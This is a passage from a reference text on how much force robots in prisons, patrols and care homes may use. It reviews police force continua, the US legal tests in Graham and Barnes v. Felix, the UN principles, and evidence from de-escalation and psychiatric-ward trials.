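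Carers have no general power to make patients comply. They normally need a patient's consent to touch them, and the law lets them restrain someone who cannot decide for themselves only on narrow grounds, to protect people from harm. A care robot therefore cannot rely on carers' powers to justify overcoming a refusal in order to finish a wash on time.

Householders may defend themselves and their families and, to a lesser degree, their property. Katko v. Briney (1971) suggests how courts could treat a household robot. In that case, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone opening a bedroom door in their unoccupied farmhouse. The gun had badly wounded a trespasser in the leg. The owners could not lawfully have shot him merely for trespassing or stealing if they had been there, and they could not use a device to do it either. The same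 objection applies to a robot that attacks intruders while the family is away.

### A decision procedure

The evidence supports a default of no force, with a narrow exception for force that a human authorises to protect a person. Where nobody outside the agency can check how it uses the exception, a full ban is safer, because Stanley's worry about rare cases becoming routine then has no answer. Where the exception exists, an operator can work through these questions and stop at the first "no":

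1. Could the person or organisation operating the robot lawfully use this force themselves?
2. Is a person in imminent danger of physical harm, leaving aside any risk to the robot or other property?
3. Would every milder option fail, including waiting, talking, sending a human or moving the robot away?
4. Would the robot's force replace equal or greater force, or prevent serious injury that nobody else could stop in time?
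5. Is the harm it risks, including harm to bystanders, no greater than the harm it would prevent?
6. Can a named human see enough of the scene, and have enough time, to authorise this particular use or refuse it?

After a "no", the robot goes into safe withdrawal, meaning it releases anyone it is holding without dropping them, stops pushing, and moves back if that is safe. People can keep talking through it.

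The procedure normally ends at question 1 for the patient who pushes away the robot's arm, since her carer has no power to force a routine turn on her. It ends at question 2 for the prisoner who ignores the order to step back, unless the officer sees an attack coming. If the prisoner starts kicking the other man in the head and the nearest guard is a minute away, the officer may be able to answer "yes" to every question. Question 5 is then the hardest, because the spray will probably hit the victim too.

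## What police force continua offer and where they fail

Asking whether a milder option would work requires a ranking of options from mild to harsh. Police agencies have written such rankings, called force continua, for decades. A force continuum matches levels of resistance to permitted levels of force. It looks like a ready-made rule for a robot because software could apply it almost unchanged.

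### The five steps

The best-known example comes from the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The National Institute of Justice (2009), in *The Use-of-Force Continuum*, sets out five steps:

1. Officer presence. The officer uses no force, and simply being there may deter a crime or calm people down.
2. Verbalisation. Officers give calm instructions, such as a request for identification, and may then raise their voices and shorten the orders to "Stop" or "Don't move".
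3. Empty-hand control. Officers use their bodies. Soft techniques are grabs, holds and joint locks, and hard techniques are punches and kicks.
4. Less-lethal methods. Officers hit someone with a baton or projectile, spray chemicals, or use a stun device such as a Taser.
5. Lethal force. Officers use a gun or another deadly weapon, which they should do only against a serious threat to themselves or someone else.

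An officer may move from one part of the scale to another within seconds. The City of Richmond, Virginia (2019) reuses the same definitions in slides for its police.

These steps mainly describe what the officer does. A full continuum also grades what the other person does, from passive resistance (not complying) through active resistance (pulling away or blocking) to assaultive resistance. A simple policy might allow words and a guiding hand against passive resistance, holds against active resistance, and spray, strikes or a stun device against assaultive resistance. It would reserve lethal force for attacks that threaten death or serious injury. Each pairing sets the most force allowed, so an officer who may hold a man for pulling his arm away may also let go and talk to him.

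Real policies are less tidy. Terrill, Paoline and Ingram (2011), in *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes*, surveyed a random sample of American agencies by post and then examined eight city departments closely. St. Petersburg, Florida, printed its policy as a grid, with six levels of resistance on one axis, six levels of force on the other and ticks where they matched. Someone who showed "aggressive physical" resistance could face anything up to "incapacitating control", one level below deadly force. Four of the other cities drew the line for spray and stun devices in different places:

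| City | Least resistance that allowed spray | Least resistance that allowed a stun device |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque | Verbal | Verbal |
| Knoxville | Defensive | Defensive |
| Portland | Defensive | Defensive |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | Defensive | More than defensive |

At the time of the study, Albuquerque's policy let an officer use a stun device on a man who only argued, while Charlotte's allowed it only if he did more than pull away. The departments also used different terms. Charlotte used "active aggression" for behaviour beyond "defensive" resistance, which is roughly what this reference calls active resistance, while St. Petersburg ranked "active physical" resistance below the aggressive kind. Officers can learn the local meaning, but a manufacturer selling one robot to both cities would have to program two sets of definitions.

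### Graham, Barnes and the reasonable officer

The legal test that takes precedence over any American continuum has no steps. It comes from Graham v. Connor, a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017), which eleven American police leadership and labour organisations jointly wrote and revised in 2020, recounts the facts of the case. Graham, a diabetic, went into a shop for orange juice to counter an insulin reaction, saw the queue and quickly left. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Police handcuffed Graham, who suffered several injuries despite attempts to tell the officers about his condition. They released him once Connor confirmed that nobody had committed a crime in the shop.

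The Court held that force must be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. It named three factors: the severity of the suspected crime, whether the person posed an immediate threat to anyone, and whether he was actively resisting arrest or trying to escape. *The "No 20/20 Hindsight" Rule*, from the federal police trainers at FLETC, treats these factors as a partial checklist of possible reasons for force. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Particular Rights—Fourth Amendment—Unreasonable Seizure of Person—Excessive Force*, adds others, including how long the officers had to decide, what alternatives they had and how many lives were at risk.

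The test depends on what the officer knew, which with a robot means what the operator could see and hear through it. If the robot has a poor microphone, the operator might never hear someone explain that a man needs sugar, and an agency should not gain a legal excuse by buying bad equipment.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging a police shooting must consider everything relevant that led up to it, such as the reason for the stop and the earlier conduct of both people. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes began to drive away, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts applied a "moment-of-threat" rule and considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and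 plainly in danger. The Supreme Court rejected that rule but left open whether it counts against an officer that he helped create the danger, for example by jumping onto the car.

In September 2025 the appeals court reviewed the whole stop in *Barnes v. Felix* and still ruled for the officer. Higginbotham (2025) wrote the opinion, though he had written in 2024 that he would find the shooting unreasonable if he could consider all the circumstances. In between, four Supreme Court justices had written separately to stress the dangers of fleeing drivers, and his new opinion relies heavily on theirs. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fomby and Fomby (2026) asked the Supreme Court on behalf of Barnes's mother to take the case up again. If an experienced judge can reach both conclusions about the same few minutes, nobody can give a robot the test as an instruction.

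The longer time frame is more useful to people writing robot rules. Suppose an operator drives a robot up to a frightened man, corners him and sprays him when he lashes out. The man is attacking when he is sprayed, perhaps with a bystander in reach, but a fair review would start with the operator's decision to corner him.

Graham covers stops and arrests. For convicted prisoners, American courts apply a test more favourable to guards, judging whether they used force in good faith to restore discipline or maliciously to cause harm. That test gives an operator even less guidance about how much force is too much.

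### The UN's stricter standard

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are guidance for governments, not a treaty, but they set a stricter standard for officers. Officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may use force only if other means don't work or have no prospect of working. When they cannot avoid force, they must keep it in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the lawful aim, and minimise injury. They may use force against people in custody only when it is strictly necessary for security and order or when someone's safety is threatened.

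The American police organisations accept part of this. Their consensus policy permits force only when "no reasonably effective alternative appears to exist", which is close to necessity. But in their discussion paper they read Graham as requiring only a reasonable option, not the minimum amount of force. Necessity therefore determines whether officers may use force, but the amount need only be reasonable. Some departments go further. Seattle requires force to be "objectively reasonable, necessary, and proportional", as quoted in the City of Rochester's list of police policies and reports.

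The standards could lead to different judgments about the prisoner who will not step back. A short burst of spray might pass a reasonableness test as one of several tolerable responses. Order in the yard is a lawful aim under the UN principles, but the officer would have to explain why waiting two minutes for a colleague held no promise of achieving it.

Under the principles, governments should also equip officers with shields, helmets and bullet-proof vehicles so that they need weapons less. A remotely operated robot protects officers as a shield does, so by this principle it should reduce their need for weapons. Another principle calls for careful evaluation of "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to reduce the danger to uninvolved people. A spray that covers both men in a fight needs this evaluation before an agency mounts it on a robot.

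### Why many police leaders dislike the ladder

Drawing a continuum as a ladder suggests that an officer must start at the lowest level of force and work up. The consensus paper gives the example of an officer facing a deadly threat, who should not have to try a hold and then a stun device before drawing a gun. The eleven organisations therefore "strongly discouraged" continua and preferred models that let officers go straight to whatever level of force is reasonable.

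The objection is mostly to a misreading of the continuum, that officers must go through every step in order. The National Institute of Justice expects officers to skip steps, and Charlotte's policy specifically denied that it was a "step by step progression". Still, a diagram is badly designed if people misread it under stress. The opposite misreading may be worse for the person facing the officer. When an order fails, an officer may feel entitled to use the next level of force, even though the refusal hasn't made the situation more dangerous.

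Agencies also disagree about the levels of a continuum. Terrill and colleagues found that over 80% of responding agencies used a continuum, 73% of them in a linear form, but counted 123 different arrangements of force and 23 of resistance. Among departments that explicitly paired force with resistance, the most common pairing accounted for only 20%. About 30% of agencies placed chemical spray with pain-compliance techniques, another 30% with punches and kicks, and just over a third with batons. Agencies disagreed nearly as much about stun devices, which almost 60% ranked with batons, a quarter with punches and kicks, 13.1% with pain compliance, and 2% with deadly force.

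A continuum may also rank types of force in the wrong order. *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy* tested one city department's ladder against a year of its force records. It used categorical regression with optimal scaling, which estimates the order and spacing of the rungs from the data instead of assuming them. The data did not support the department's order, and the paper questions the common practice of ranking physical force below less-lethal tools. The study covers only one department, but the doubt is reasonable because a punch can break a jaw, while the effects of spray usually wear off. Spray may still be worse for someone with severe asthma.

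Better evidence on injuries might settle part of the order of force options on a continuum. But in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024) note that there is little consensus on which less-lethal weapons best reduce the risk of injury. They cite estimates that American police injure more than 70,000 people a year.

A continuum also may not protect an agency in court. An officer can follow the department's continuum and still violate the Constitution, or break the department's rules without violating it. American courts disagree on whether a jury may hear about the department's policy. The consensus paper therefore warns against phrases such as "exhaust all means", which could hold officers to a higher standard than the law does. That concern is sensible for an employer facing lawsuits, but the public may want a higher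 standard for a machine.

### Loops instead of ladders

Some forces adopted decision models, which set out steps for thinking through an incident but don't rank the options. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American organisation of police leaders, adapted its Critical Decision-Making Model from one that British police use. It has five steps: collecting information, assessing the threats and risks, considering legal powers and policy, choosing among the options, then acting and reviewing. After the last step, the officer starts again with whatever has changed. Ethics, proportionality and the value of human life are at the centre of its diagram. New York's police had adopted the model in training by 2020, according to a city report that Rochester cites.

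When the prisoner stays put, an officer following the loop would first ask why. The prisoner may be frightened of the other man or hard of hearing. The answer changes the risks and therefore the options, and a refusal does not move the officer to the next level of force.

Because the model sets no limits of its own, two conscientious officers can follow every step and reach different answers. It therefore suits the human operating a robot but is nearly useless as a safeguard in the robot's software. Colorado Springs' attempt at a compromise shows how hard it is to avoid a ranking. The city drew its force options as a wheel around an officer, with lethal force between chemical agents and soft holds so that no progression was visible. But the written policy beside the wheel still listed levels of resistance in ascending order and linked them to suitable force.

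### Do stricter policies go with less force?

The best direct evidence on less-lethal force is William Terrill and Eugene Paoline's *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017), which compared 3,340 use-of-force incidents from three American agencies whose policies differed in direction and strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy consistently used force less readily than those under more permissive ones. This finding supports strict rules, but three agencies are a small sample of policies, and the strictest agency may also have had closer supervision or different training. The data also cover only incidents in which officers used force, so they reveal little about encounters that ended without any.

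The study cites earlier research on guns that similarly linked stricter lethal-force policies to fewer police shootings and smaller racial disparities. The criminologist James Fyfe found that New York officers fired their guns about 30% less often after the department tightened its rules in 1972. Comparing one department before and after a change avoids some of the differences between cities, but other things also changed in New York during those years.

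The eight-city study by Terrill and colleagues gives reason not to expect too much from a policy's design. They collected two years of force reports, complaints and lawsuits, surveyed patrol officers, and ranked the departments on several outcomes. St. Petersburg, which used a grid, had the fewest injuries to citizens and the lowest rate of complaints, but its officers gave their policy the lowest rating for usefulness. Knoxville's officers liked their policy best and were injured most. Columbus listed eight levels of force without explicitly linking them to resistance. Its officers used the least force relative to the resistance they met, but the third-most relative to their workload.

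The researchers declined to endorse any one policy. Rankings of eight cities cannot separate the effect of drawing a policy as a grid or a wheel from other differences between cities such as St. Petersburg and Columbus. Together, the studies give moderate support to strict limits on force but almost none to any particular diagram. They also concern police officers, who read a policy, remember only part of it and adapt it to their colleagues' habits. If a robot's software worked, a limit written into it would control the robot's behavior more directly than a written policy controls an officer's.

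### The ladder for a robot

Applying the continuum to a robot changes nearly every level. The version below assumes an agency that lets a robot use force to protect people when a human authorises it, the narrow exception described in the previous section.

| Step | Prison or patrol robot | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Keep, at a distance and with a way out for the person | Keep, but move away when asked |
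| Words | Keep, with a limit on volume | Keep |
| Soft hands | Empty unless grip is sensed and limited | Touch only with acceptance; release on refusal |
| Punches, kicks, joint locks | Remove | Remove |
| Spray, painful sound or light | Only with human authorisation, to protect a person | Remove |
| Batons, projectiles, stun devices | Remove | Remove |
| Lethal force | Remove | Remove |

An officer's presence works partly because people know the officer could do more. A robot may lack that authority, as the onlooker in Tempe showed, or it may have too much. A machine as heavy as PROTECT belongs at the lowest level of a force continuum only while it keeps its distance and leaves people a way out.

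Verbal commands transfer best to robots, since an officer can speak through the robot. But the institute's advice to raise the volume needs a limit, because a loud enough order hurts. The consensus policy defines less-lethal force as physical effort and excludes verbal commands, so a robot policy that copied its wording might not count a painfully loud order as force. Robot rules should define the verbal level of the continuum by how loud the sound is at the person's ear.

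People also need time to obey. The consensus policy requires officers to give them that time when it is safe, and its discussion paper adds that someone who has just been shocked by a stun device may be physically unable to respond. A man with spray in his eyes may be unable to respond too. An operator who repeats the order and sprays him again when he stumbles the wrong way is punishing him for the effects of the first burst.

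A robot differs most from an officer on the next rung, soft hands. An officer who takes someone's elbow can feel the person stiffen and ease off at once. PROTECT's operator has no comparable feedback. To use soft hands, a robot with arms would need to sense pressure wherever it touched the person, keep its grip below a safe limit, and let go when the person pulled. The rules should leave this rung empty for a robot that cannot do all three. They should exclude joint locks even for a robot with good sensors, because these work by bending a joint towards the point of injury, which varies from person to person. They should also exclude punches and kicks, which are a poor way for a robot to rescue someone beside it.

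The institute's list omits standing in someone's way, which may be what a robot does best. An operator who sees two prisoners about to fight could park the robot between them. Blocking someone's way is still force, but a stationary machine risks much less harm than spray. Blocking could be a new level between verbal commands and the use of hands, provided the robot stays still and does not trap anyone against a wall.

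The institute's list covers only impact, chemicals and electricity, so it also omits PROTECT's acoustic and light devices. A policy should assign each setting of the acoustic device to a rung, because placing the whole device on one rung would either forbid a quiet spoken order or permit a painful blast. Batons and projectiles must hit a safe part of a moving body, and a stun device can make someone fall onto concrete, so there is a strong case for removing all of them unless an agency permits them only as a substitute for lethal force.

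Barring a robot from deadly force, the top level of a force continuum, takes more than removing its guns. The consensus policy defines deadly force by its effect, as any force that creates "a substantial risk of causing death or serious bodily injury". By that definition, pinning a man under a heavy robot or driving into him may be deadly force, however the manual classifies it. San Francisco's police sorted weapons by label instead, which allowed an explosive charge to count as "intermediate".

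Officers' reasons for using more force need the same scrutiny as the levels of force themselves. The consensus paper counts the officer's size, strength, injuries and exhaustion, and the number of officers present, among the circumstances that can make force reasonable. Richmond's slides list "Injury or Exhaustion" and "Ground Position" as special circumstances. Having a flat battery or lying on its side does not entitle a robot to use more force. The exhaustion or disability of the person resisting still matters, and is usually a reason to use less force.

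### A fixed ladder as a limit on software

Some defects of a force continuum disappear when a robot follows it. A robot does not hesitate because it misremembers the policy as requiring it to try every level of force. The consensus paper says detailed policies are hard to recall in a crisis, but a robot can check a long table as easily as a short one. Inflexibility is also useful because an agency can publish the table, an inspector can test whether the robot obeys it, and the same limits apply to popular and disliked prisoners.

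The table should only set the maximum force allowed. While a prisoner merely refuses to move, the spray stays locked even if the operator presses the button. If he starts kicking another man in the head, the spray unlocks, but a human must still decide whether to use it. The software should never propose the next level of force because the last one failed or a timer ran out. Reducing force is always allowed, up to and including safe withdrawal. A later section covers how to write such limits so that a separate program can enforce them.

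A force continuum works only if somebody assigns the right level of resistance. Graham's insulin reaction looked suspicious to a trained officer, and a robot that classified a confused diabetic as an active resister would follow the continuum correctly and still use the wrong level of force every time. If the operator chooses the level instead, one button press can unlock the spray, but it at least leaves a record that someone can question later.

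Resistance is also a poor measure of danger. A prisoner who leans silently against a cell door while a man chokes inside is only blocking the way, so a continuum would not let the robot use its spray. A confused patient who slaps a nurse counts as assaultive but is hardly dangerous. One remedy is to set one limit on force based on resistance and another based on the harm somebody faces, then apply the lower. The robot could then use no extra force in response to the slap. The drawback is that the choking man would still have to wait for a guard, so an agency that adopts the rule should station guards close by.

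Programming a force continuum into a robot does not make its ranking of force options correct. A fleet of robots would apply one agency's guess about whether pepper spray is milder than a physical hold thousands of times, with no officer present to notice that a man is wheezing and decide not to spray him. The agency needs to revise the ranking as injury data accumulate, and the robot's operator needs to be able to choose less force than the continuum allows.

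A police continuum permits firmer contact when a person pulls away or pushes back. In care, resistance should have the opposite effect. If a patient pushes the robot's arm off her shoulder, the robot has a reason to let go, and that reason is stronger if she pushes harder.

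## Gaining cooperation without force

When a robot lets go of a patient or stops short of a prisoner, the patient still needs turning, and somebody still has to get the prisoner away from the man he is standing over. Force rules usually call for de-escalation at this point. Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) report in *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* that by 2021, 77 of the 100 largest American cities had policies requiring police to de-escalate where possible. These rules came before the evidence, as a 2020 review found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none in policing. Researchers have since run several police trials, but very little de-escalation research involves a robot.

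### Distance, time and words

Police disagree about whether de-escalation is a result (a peaceful end to the encounter) or a set of techniques. The police in Tempe, Arizona, list "the use of appropriate force" among the techniques. A rule for robots should not copy that wording, because an operator could then meet a duty to de-escalate by using force.

The techniques are fairly simple, and the first is to keep a distance. An officer who stays a few metres back has time to react, and the other person feels less cornered. American police trainers call this space a "reactionary gap" and teach it mainly to protect the officer. A robot needs no such protection, so its distance should depend on what the person finds threatening.

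Giving a prisoner time means pausing before acting and again after speaking. An officer who repeats an order after three seconds has not given him time to decide. Only one person should speak, because a prisoner who hears one order from the robot's loudspeaker and another from a guard at the door may not know which to follow. Each request should be short and limited to one action, such as stepping back to the wall.

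A choice gives the person some control, provided the officer can accept either answer. For example, the officer might let the prisoner choose between sitting on the bench and going indoors. The prisoner also needs a clear path and a way to comply without being humiliated in front of other prisoners, so the officer might ask the onlookers to move first. Asking why he refuses, and listening to the answer, may reveal a problem that somebody can fix.

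Engel and Cherkauskas cite a distinction between relational techniques, such as empathy and rapport, and tactical ones, such as planning and self-control. A robot is better suited to the tactical techniques because it can keep an exact distance and wait for an hour without getting irritated. Rapport is harder for a robot to build, although an officer speaking through it can build some.

Robots may also be good at backing away, which officers rarely do. A robot can usually do this with little risk, because it leaves no colleague exposed. In more than 1,300 force reports from Oklahoma City, supervisors recorded some de-escalation in nearly 90% of incidents. Officers often talked from a safe position or contained the person, but they seldom moved away or disengaged, and the reports usually described those steps as inappropriate. The figures cover only incidents that ended in force, so they don't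 reveal how often talking worked.

### Police trials

The best-known course is Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics (ICAT), which the Police Executive Research Forum developed in 2016. It builds on the decision loop described in the previous section and covers encounters with people who are behaving erratically and have no gun. In the course's first large trial, police in Louisville, Kentucky, trained 1,049 officers between February and November 2019, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations.

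In a stepped-wedge design, the researchers sorted nine patrol divisions into three groups and drew the order of training at random. They compared officers who had taken the course with those still waiting for it. After training, the number of people subjected to force fell by about 28% relative to the comparison group, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. Injuries to citizens fell about as much as force did, so the drop in those injuries probably came from officers using force on fewer people, not just from using it more gently.

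The trial has some weaknesses. Louisville recorded 124 injured citizens in 2018, and chance would typically move such a count by about 11 in either direction. A fall of a quarter is more than noise, but not by a wide margin. No untrained group remained after November 2019, so the researchers could compare the last five months of data only with earlier months, and those five months include the start of the pandemic. The force count also left out control holds that hurt nobody, such as a hand on the elbow. A robot with arms might use this kind of contact, and the trial can't show whether officers used it less.

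Indianapolis repeated the experiment with an eight-hour course, half the length of Louisville's. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (August 2025) covers 1,563 officers in six districts who took the course. The number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% and the number injured by 25.2%, with no significant rise in injuries to officers. Arrests also fell, but not by enough to explain these reductions. Officers' attitudes improved immediately after the course, but many of those gains later faded. The city had dropped the practice scenarios, which many trainers consider the most valuable part.

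British police tested a different approach, a course made up mostly of practice scenarios. Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* summarises the trial, which Sanders and colleagues published in 2025. In Avon and Somerset, 1,843 frontline officers took the redesigned personal safety course over twelve months. They acted out fights, searches and domestic incidents, taking turns as the officer, the member of the public and an observer. Trained officers were 8% to 11% less likely to use force in a given week, or about 0.7 fewer uses per officer per year. Injuries to the public fell by roughly a third, and injuries to officers did not rise.

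In the British study, officers took the course when their refresher training fell due, not by random assignment. This timing should be close to random unless due dates are related to experience or posting. The course also covered physical skills and judging threats, so the study tested more than de-escalation.

Engel and Cherkauskas list the other trials that measured officers' behaviour on duty. Engel led the Louisville and Indianapolis trials, so she is partly reviewing her own work, but their table includes the trials that failed.

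| Place | Course | Officers trained | Effect on force | Effect on injuries to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT, 16 hours | 1,049 | Down 28% | Down 26% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, 8 hours | 1,563 | Down 20% | Down 25% |
| Camden County, New Jersey | ICAT | 432 | Down 40% against other departments; no clear effect on serious force in the officer-level analysis | Not measured |
| Chicago | Situational Decision-making, 16 hours | 2,070 | Down 23% | Not measured |
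| Avon and Somerset | Personal safety, 12 hours | 1,843 | 8–11% less likely in a given week | Down by about a third |
| Cincinnati | Local course derived from ICAT, 12 hours | 893 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics and Trust, 13–27 hours | 451 | No clear effect | Not measured |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence, 11 hours | 294 | No clear effect | Not measured |
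| Tempe | PATROL, 10 hours | 216 | No clear effect overall | Down 58% |

Engel and Cherkauskas conclude that only two of the six American curricula, ICAT and Chicago's, have reduced force. The sizes of the trials are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Every trial with more than 1,000 officers found a reduction, and every smaller one found no clear overall effect, apart from Camden's, which had a mixed result. Force is rare, so a trial of 216 officers could easily miss a 20% reduction. Some of the courses that showed no clear effect may therefore work about as well as ICAT.

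Critics of de-escalation warn that slower responses put officers at risk. None of these trials found that injuries to officers rose, and in Louisville they fell. The objection mostly does not apply to a robot operated from a control room, though delay can still endanger a third person.

### Did people cooperate, or did officers hold back?

These trials tested training, which works by changing how officers behave. Force could have fallen because officers talked more people into complying, or because they put up with more refusal, waited longer or let minor matters drop. Either change would be good, but only the first would give a robot's operator a way to get the prisoner to step back. If force fell because officers held back, a rule that locks the robot's spray already provides most of the benefit.

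The evidence on this point is thin. In Avon and Somerset, arrests, searches and calls for service stayed stable, so officers apparently still got their work done. In Tempe and Virginia Beach, body-camera footage showed trained officers using the taught skills more often, but neither trial found a clear overall fall in force. Either the trials were too small or the skills matter less than trainers think. No trial has measured the separate effect of a single technique, such as standing further back.

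Indianapolis dropped scenario practice and still reduced force, while Avon and Somerset reduced force with a course made up mostly of scenarios, which makes it even harder to say which part of a course matters. The common feature of the successful programmes seems to be that the department told most of its officers, at length, that it wanted less force. In both ICAT cities, officers who thought their colleagues and supervisors supported the training reported using it more. This lesson applies more easily to a robot's operators, who also have supervisors, than to the robot's script.

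### Hospital trials

Psychiatric wards have a longer record of trying to prevent confrontations. The Safewards trial, reported in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015), randomised 31 wards at 15 hospitals in and around London. Sixteen wards adopted ten changes in how staff dealt with patients. Nurses had to say something good about each patient at shift handover. They watched for bad news a patient might receive and talked it through promptly. After frightening incidents, they explained what had happened to everyone on the ward. They also kept a box of soothing objects, such as music players and textured blankets, for agitated patients. Staff elected their best de-escalator, who taught the others.

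The other 15 wards received a programme to improve staff health, with pedometers and healthy snacks. The researchers told both groups to expect fewer incidents, so expectation alone should not explain a difference. At the end of each shift, the nurses in charge recorded eight kinds of containment and 22 kinds of conflict, including verbal abuse, self-harm and attempts to run away.

Conflict on the Safewards wards fell by 15.0% relative to the comparison wards (95% interval 5.6% to 23.7%), and containment fell by 26.4% (9.9% to 34.3%). Containment covers much more than restraint, including forced medication, seclusion (shutting a patient alone in a room) and special observation (keeping a close watch on a patient). The 26.4% fall could therefore come largely from less observation, so it is weak evidence of how often nurses held patients down.

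The reductions also apply only to shifts that had at least one incident. The share of shifts with no incidents did not change significantly. Nurses returned fewer than half of the forms in the final eight weeks. Bowers and colleagues found that, to cancel the result, each shift missing beyond the baseline level on the Safewards wards would have needed about one extra containment event or two extra conflict events. That makes the finding fairly robust, though the trial lasted only 24 weeks, including baseline.

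Most of the ten changes took effect before anyone refused anything. Similarly, staff who know that the nursing-home patient's shoulder hurts in the morning would schedule turning her for later in the day. A robot could carry out that plan, but people would have to make it.

Safe Steps, an Australian programme, focuses on the confrontation itself. Nurses learn a four-step conversation in which they give the person a chance to explain, listen, agree on what happens next and help the person act on it. *Maximising relational capabilities and minimising restrictive practices in acute mental health units* (Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues, 2025) compared three units in New South Wales that used the programme with three that did not. Over a year, the rate of restrictive events (seclusion, physical restraint and sedating injections) was 35% lower in the Safe Steps units.

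That result is weaker than it looks because Daguman and colleagues did not randomise the units, which chose to join. In the year before the programme, the same units already had an estimated rate 46% below the others, though the estimate was too uncertain to show a clear difference. In the raw counts, which are more useful, restrictive events fell by 26% in the Safe Steps units, from 1,395 to 1,028, and by 20% in the comparison units, from 2,420 to 1,940. The comparison units therefore saw most of the same improvement without the programme.

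Physical restraint, the outcome closest to what a robot arm might do, fell from 133 to 121 events with Safe Steps and from 165 to 128 without it. By the last quarter, no measured outcome in the Safe Steps units was significantly below its baseline. Nurses recorded that aggression dropped in 81% of the episodes they tried to calm, by an average of 1.2 points on a six-point scale, but they were rating their own work, and many people would have calmed down anyway. Safe Steps is a sensible script for a conversation, but the evidence for it is weak. Safewards, a broader change in how a ward treats people, has better evidence.

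### Do people do what a robot tells them?

Laboratory studies give mixed results on how readily people cooperate with robots. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, reviews them as background to the experiment described below. In one study, volunteers doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did. In another, people complied less with punishments when a robot gave them. People obeyed a robot security guard more often when they saw it as more humanlike, but several other studies that varied how human a robot seemed found no effect.

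Giving the robot more authority increased compliance in one experiment and reduced it in another. Compliance did not differ significantly between a playful and a factual tone, but it increased when the tone matched the seriousness of the task. A designer can conclude little from this except that a robot should sound serious when making serious requests.

A few of the findings McClurg lists favour harshness. People complied more when a robot used negative feedback than when it used praise, and more with coercive language than with an offer of reward. It would be a mistake to design a guard robot around these findings. The one on negative feedback came from a study about saving energy, where volunteers had little to lose by giving in. A frightened or angry person may respond to a threat by fighting. Threats also stop working once people learn that nothing follows them, as happened with the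 robot in Tempe that ordered an onlooker off the campus.

The evidence for politeness is stronger, but it covers a narrower effect. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) summarises studies in which people trusted polite robots more, found them less intrusive, let them pass in crowds and gave them priority in a lift. Results were mixed when a robot tried to get people to carry out tasks of their own. In one healthcare study, direct speech combined with polite gestures generally made patients more likely to follow advice. People may be less willing to leave a warm lobby at night, which could mean losing a place to sleep, than to step aside for a few seconds.

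Research on guard robots has mostly measured what people think of them. *Politeness Counts*, by Inbar and Meyer, examined perceptions of peacekeeping robots (cited in *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction*, 2021). In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people online a two-minute video of a security robot that could harm someone, then asked how much they trusted it. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, an experiment with 340 people, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) varied how much the robot could decide for itself and how benevolent it was, and again measured people's trust and their wish to see such robots in use.

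*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) likewise examined trust and willingness to endorse the robots, but varied the robots' reliability and stated intent. An agency needs this kind of research to judge whether the public will accept a robot. The research can't predict whether a man on a bench will get up when a robot asks him to, because people watching a video aren't being asked to do anything themselves. Hangzhou's traffic robots are still the largest field case, though there are doubts, as already noted, about what caused the fall in violations.

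### A robot against a gunman

McClurg's own experiment tested robots against someone determined not to cooperate. In it, 150 men with an average age of 23.5 played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School and tried to shoot as many people as they could in five minutes. In most conditions, two simulated robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way. An "aggressive" robot raced to where software predicted the shooter would be in five seconds, and a "passive" one followed five metres behind. Some robots also used a siren and flashing lights, and some of these released smoke too.

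| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no siren, lights or smoke | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The most effective version of the robot cut the number of victims by 46.6%. Most of the reduction came with the smoke, which made it hard to aim. Adding the siren and lights to an aggressive robot made no significant difference. A robot that only drove in front of the shooter reduced victims by about 9%, which is small compared with the variation between players. None of the robots tried to persuade anyone. Smoke that keeps a shooter from seeing his targets is a physical means of making him stop, so it counts as force. The experiment is therefore evidence for obstruction, not for de-escalation.

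The simulation also favored the robots, which had no sensor errors and moved 30% faster than the shooter could walk. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether smoke would slow people trying to escape. McClurg took the comparison group without a robot from an earlier study. An earlier comparison had found that role-players match real shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims, which is some reassurance, though a player risks nothing by ignoring a robot. For a prison or a car park, the useful result is that the presence of a robot, even one that gets in the way, does little to stop a determined person.

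### The robot in the school de-escalation room

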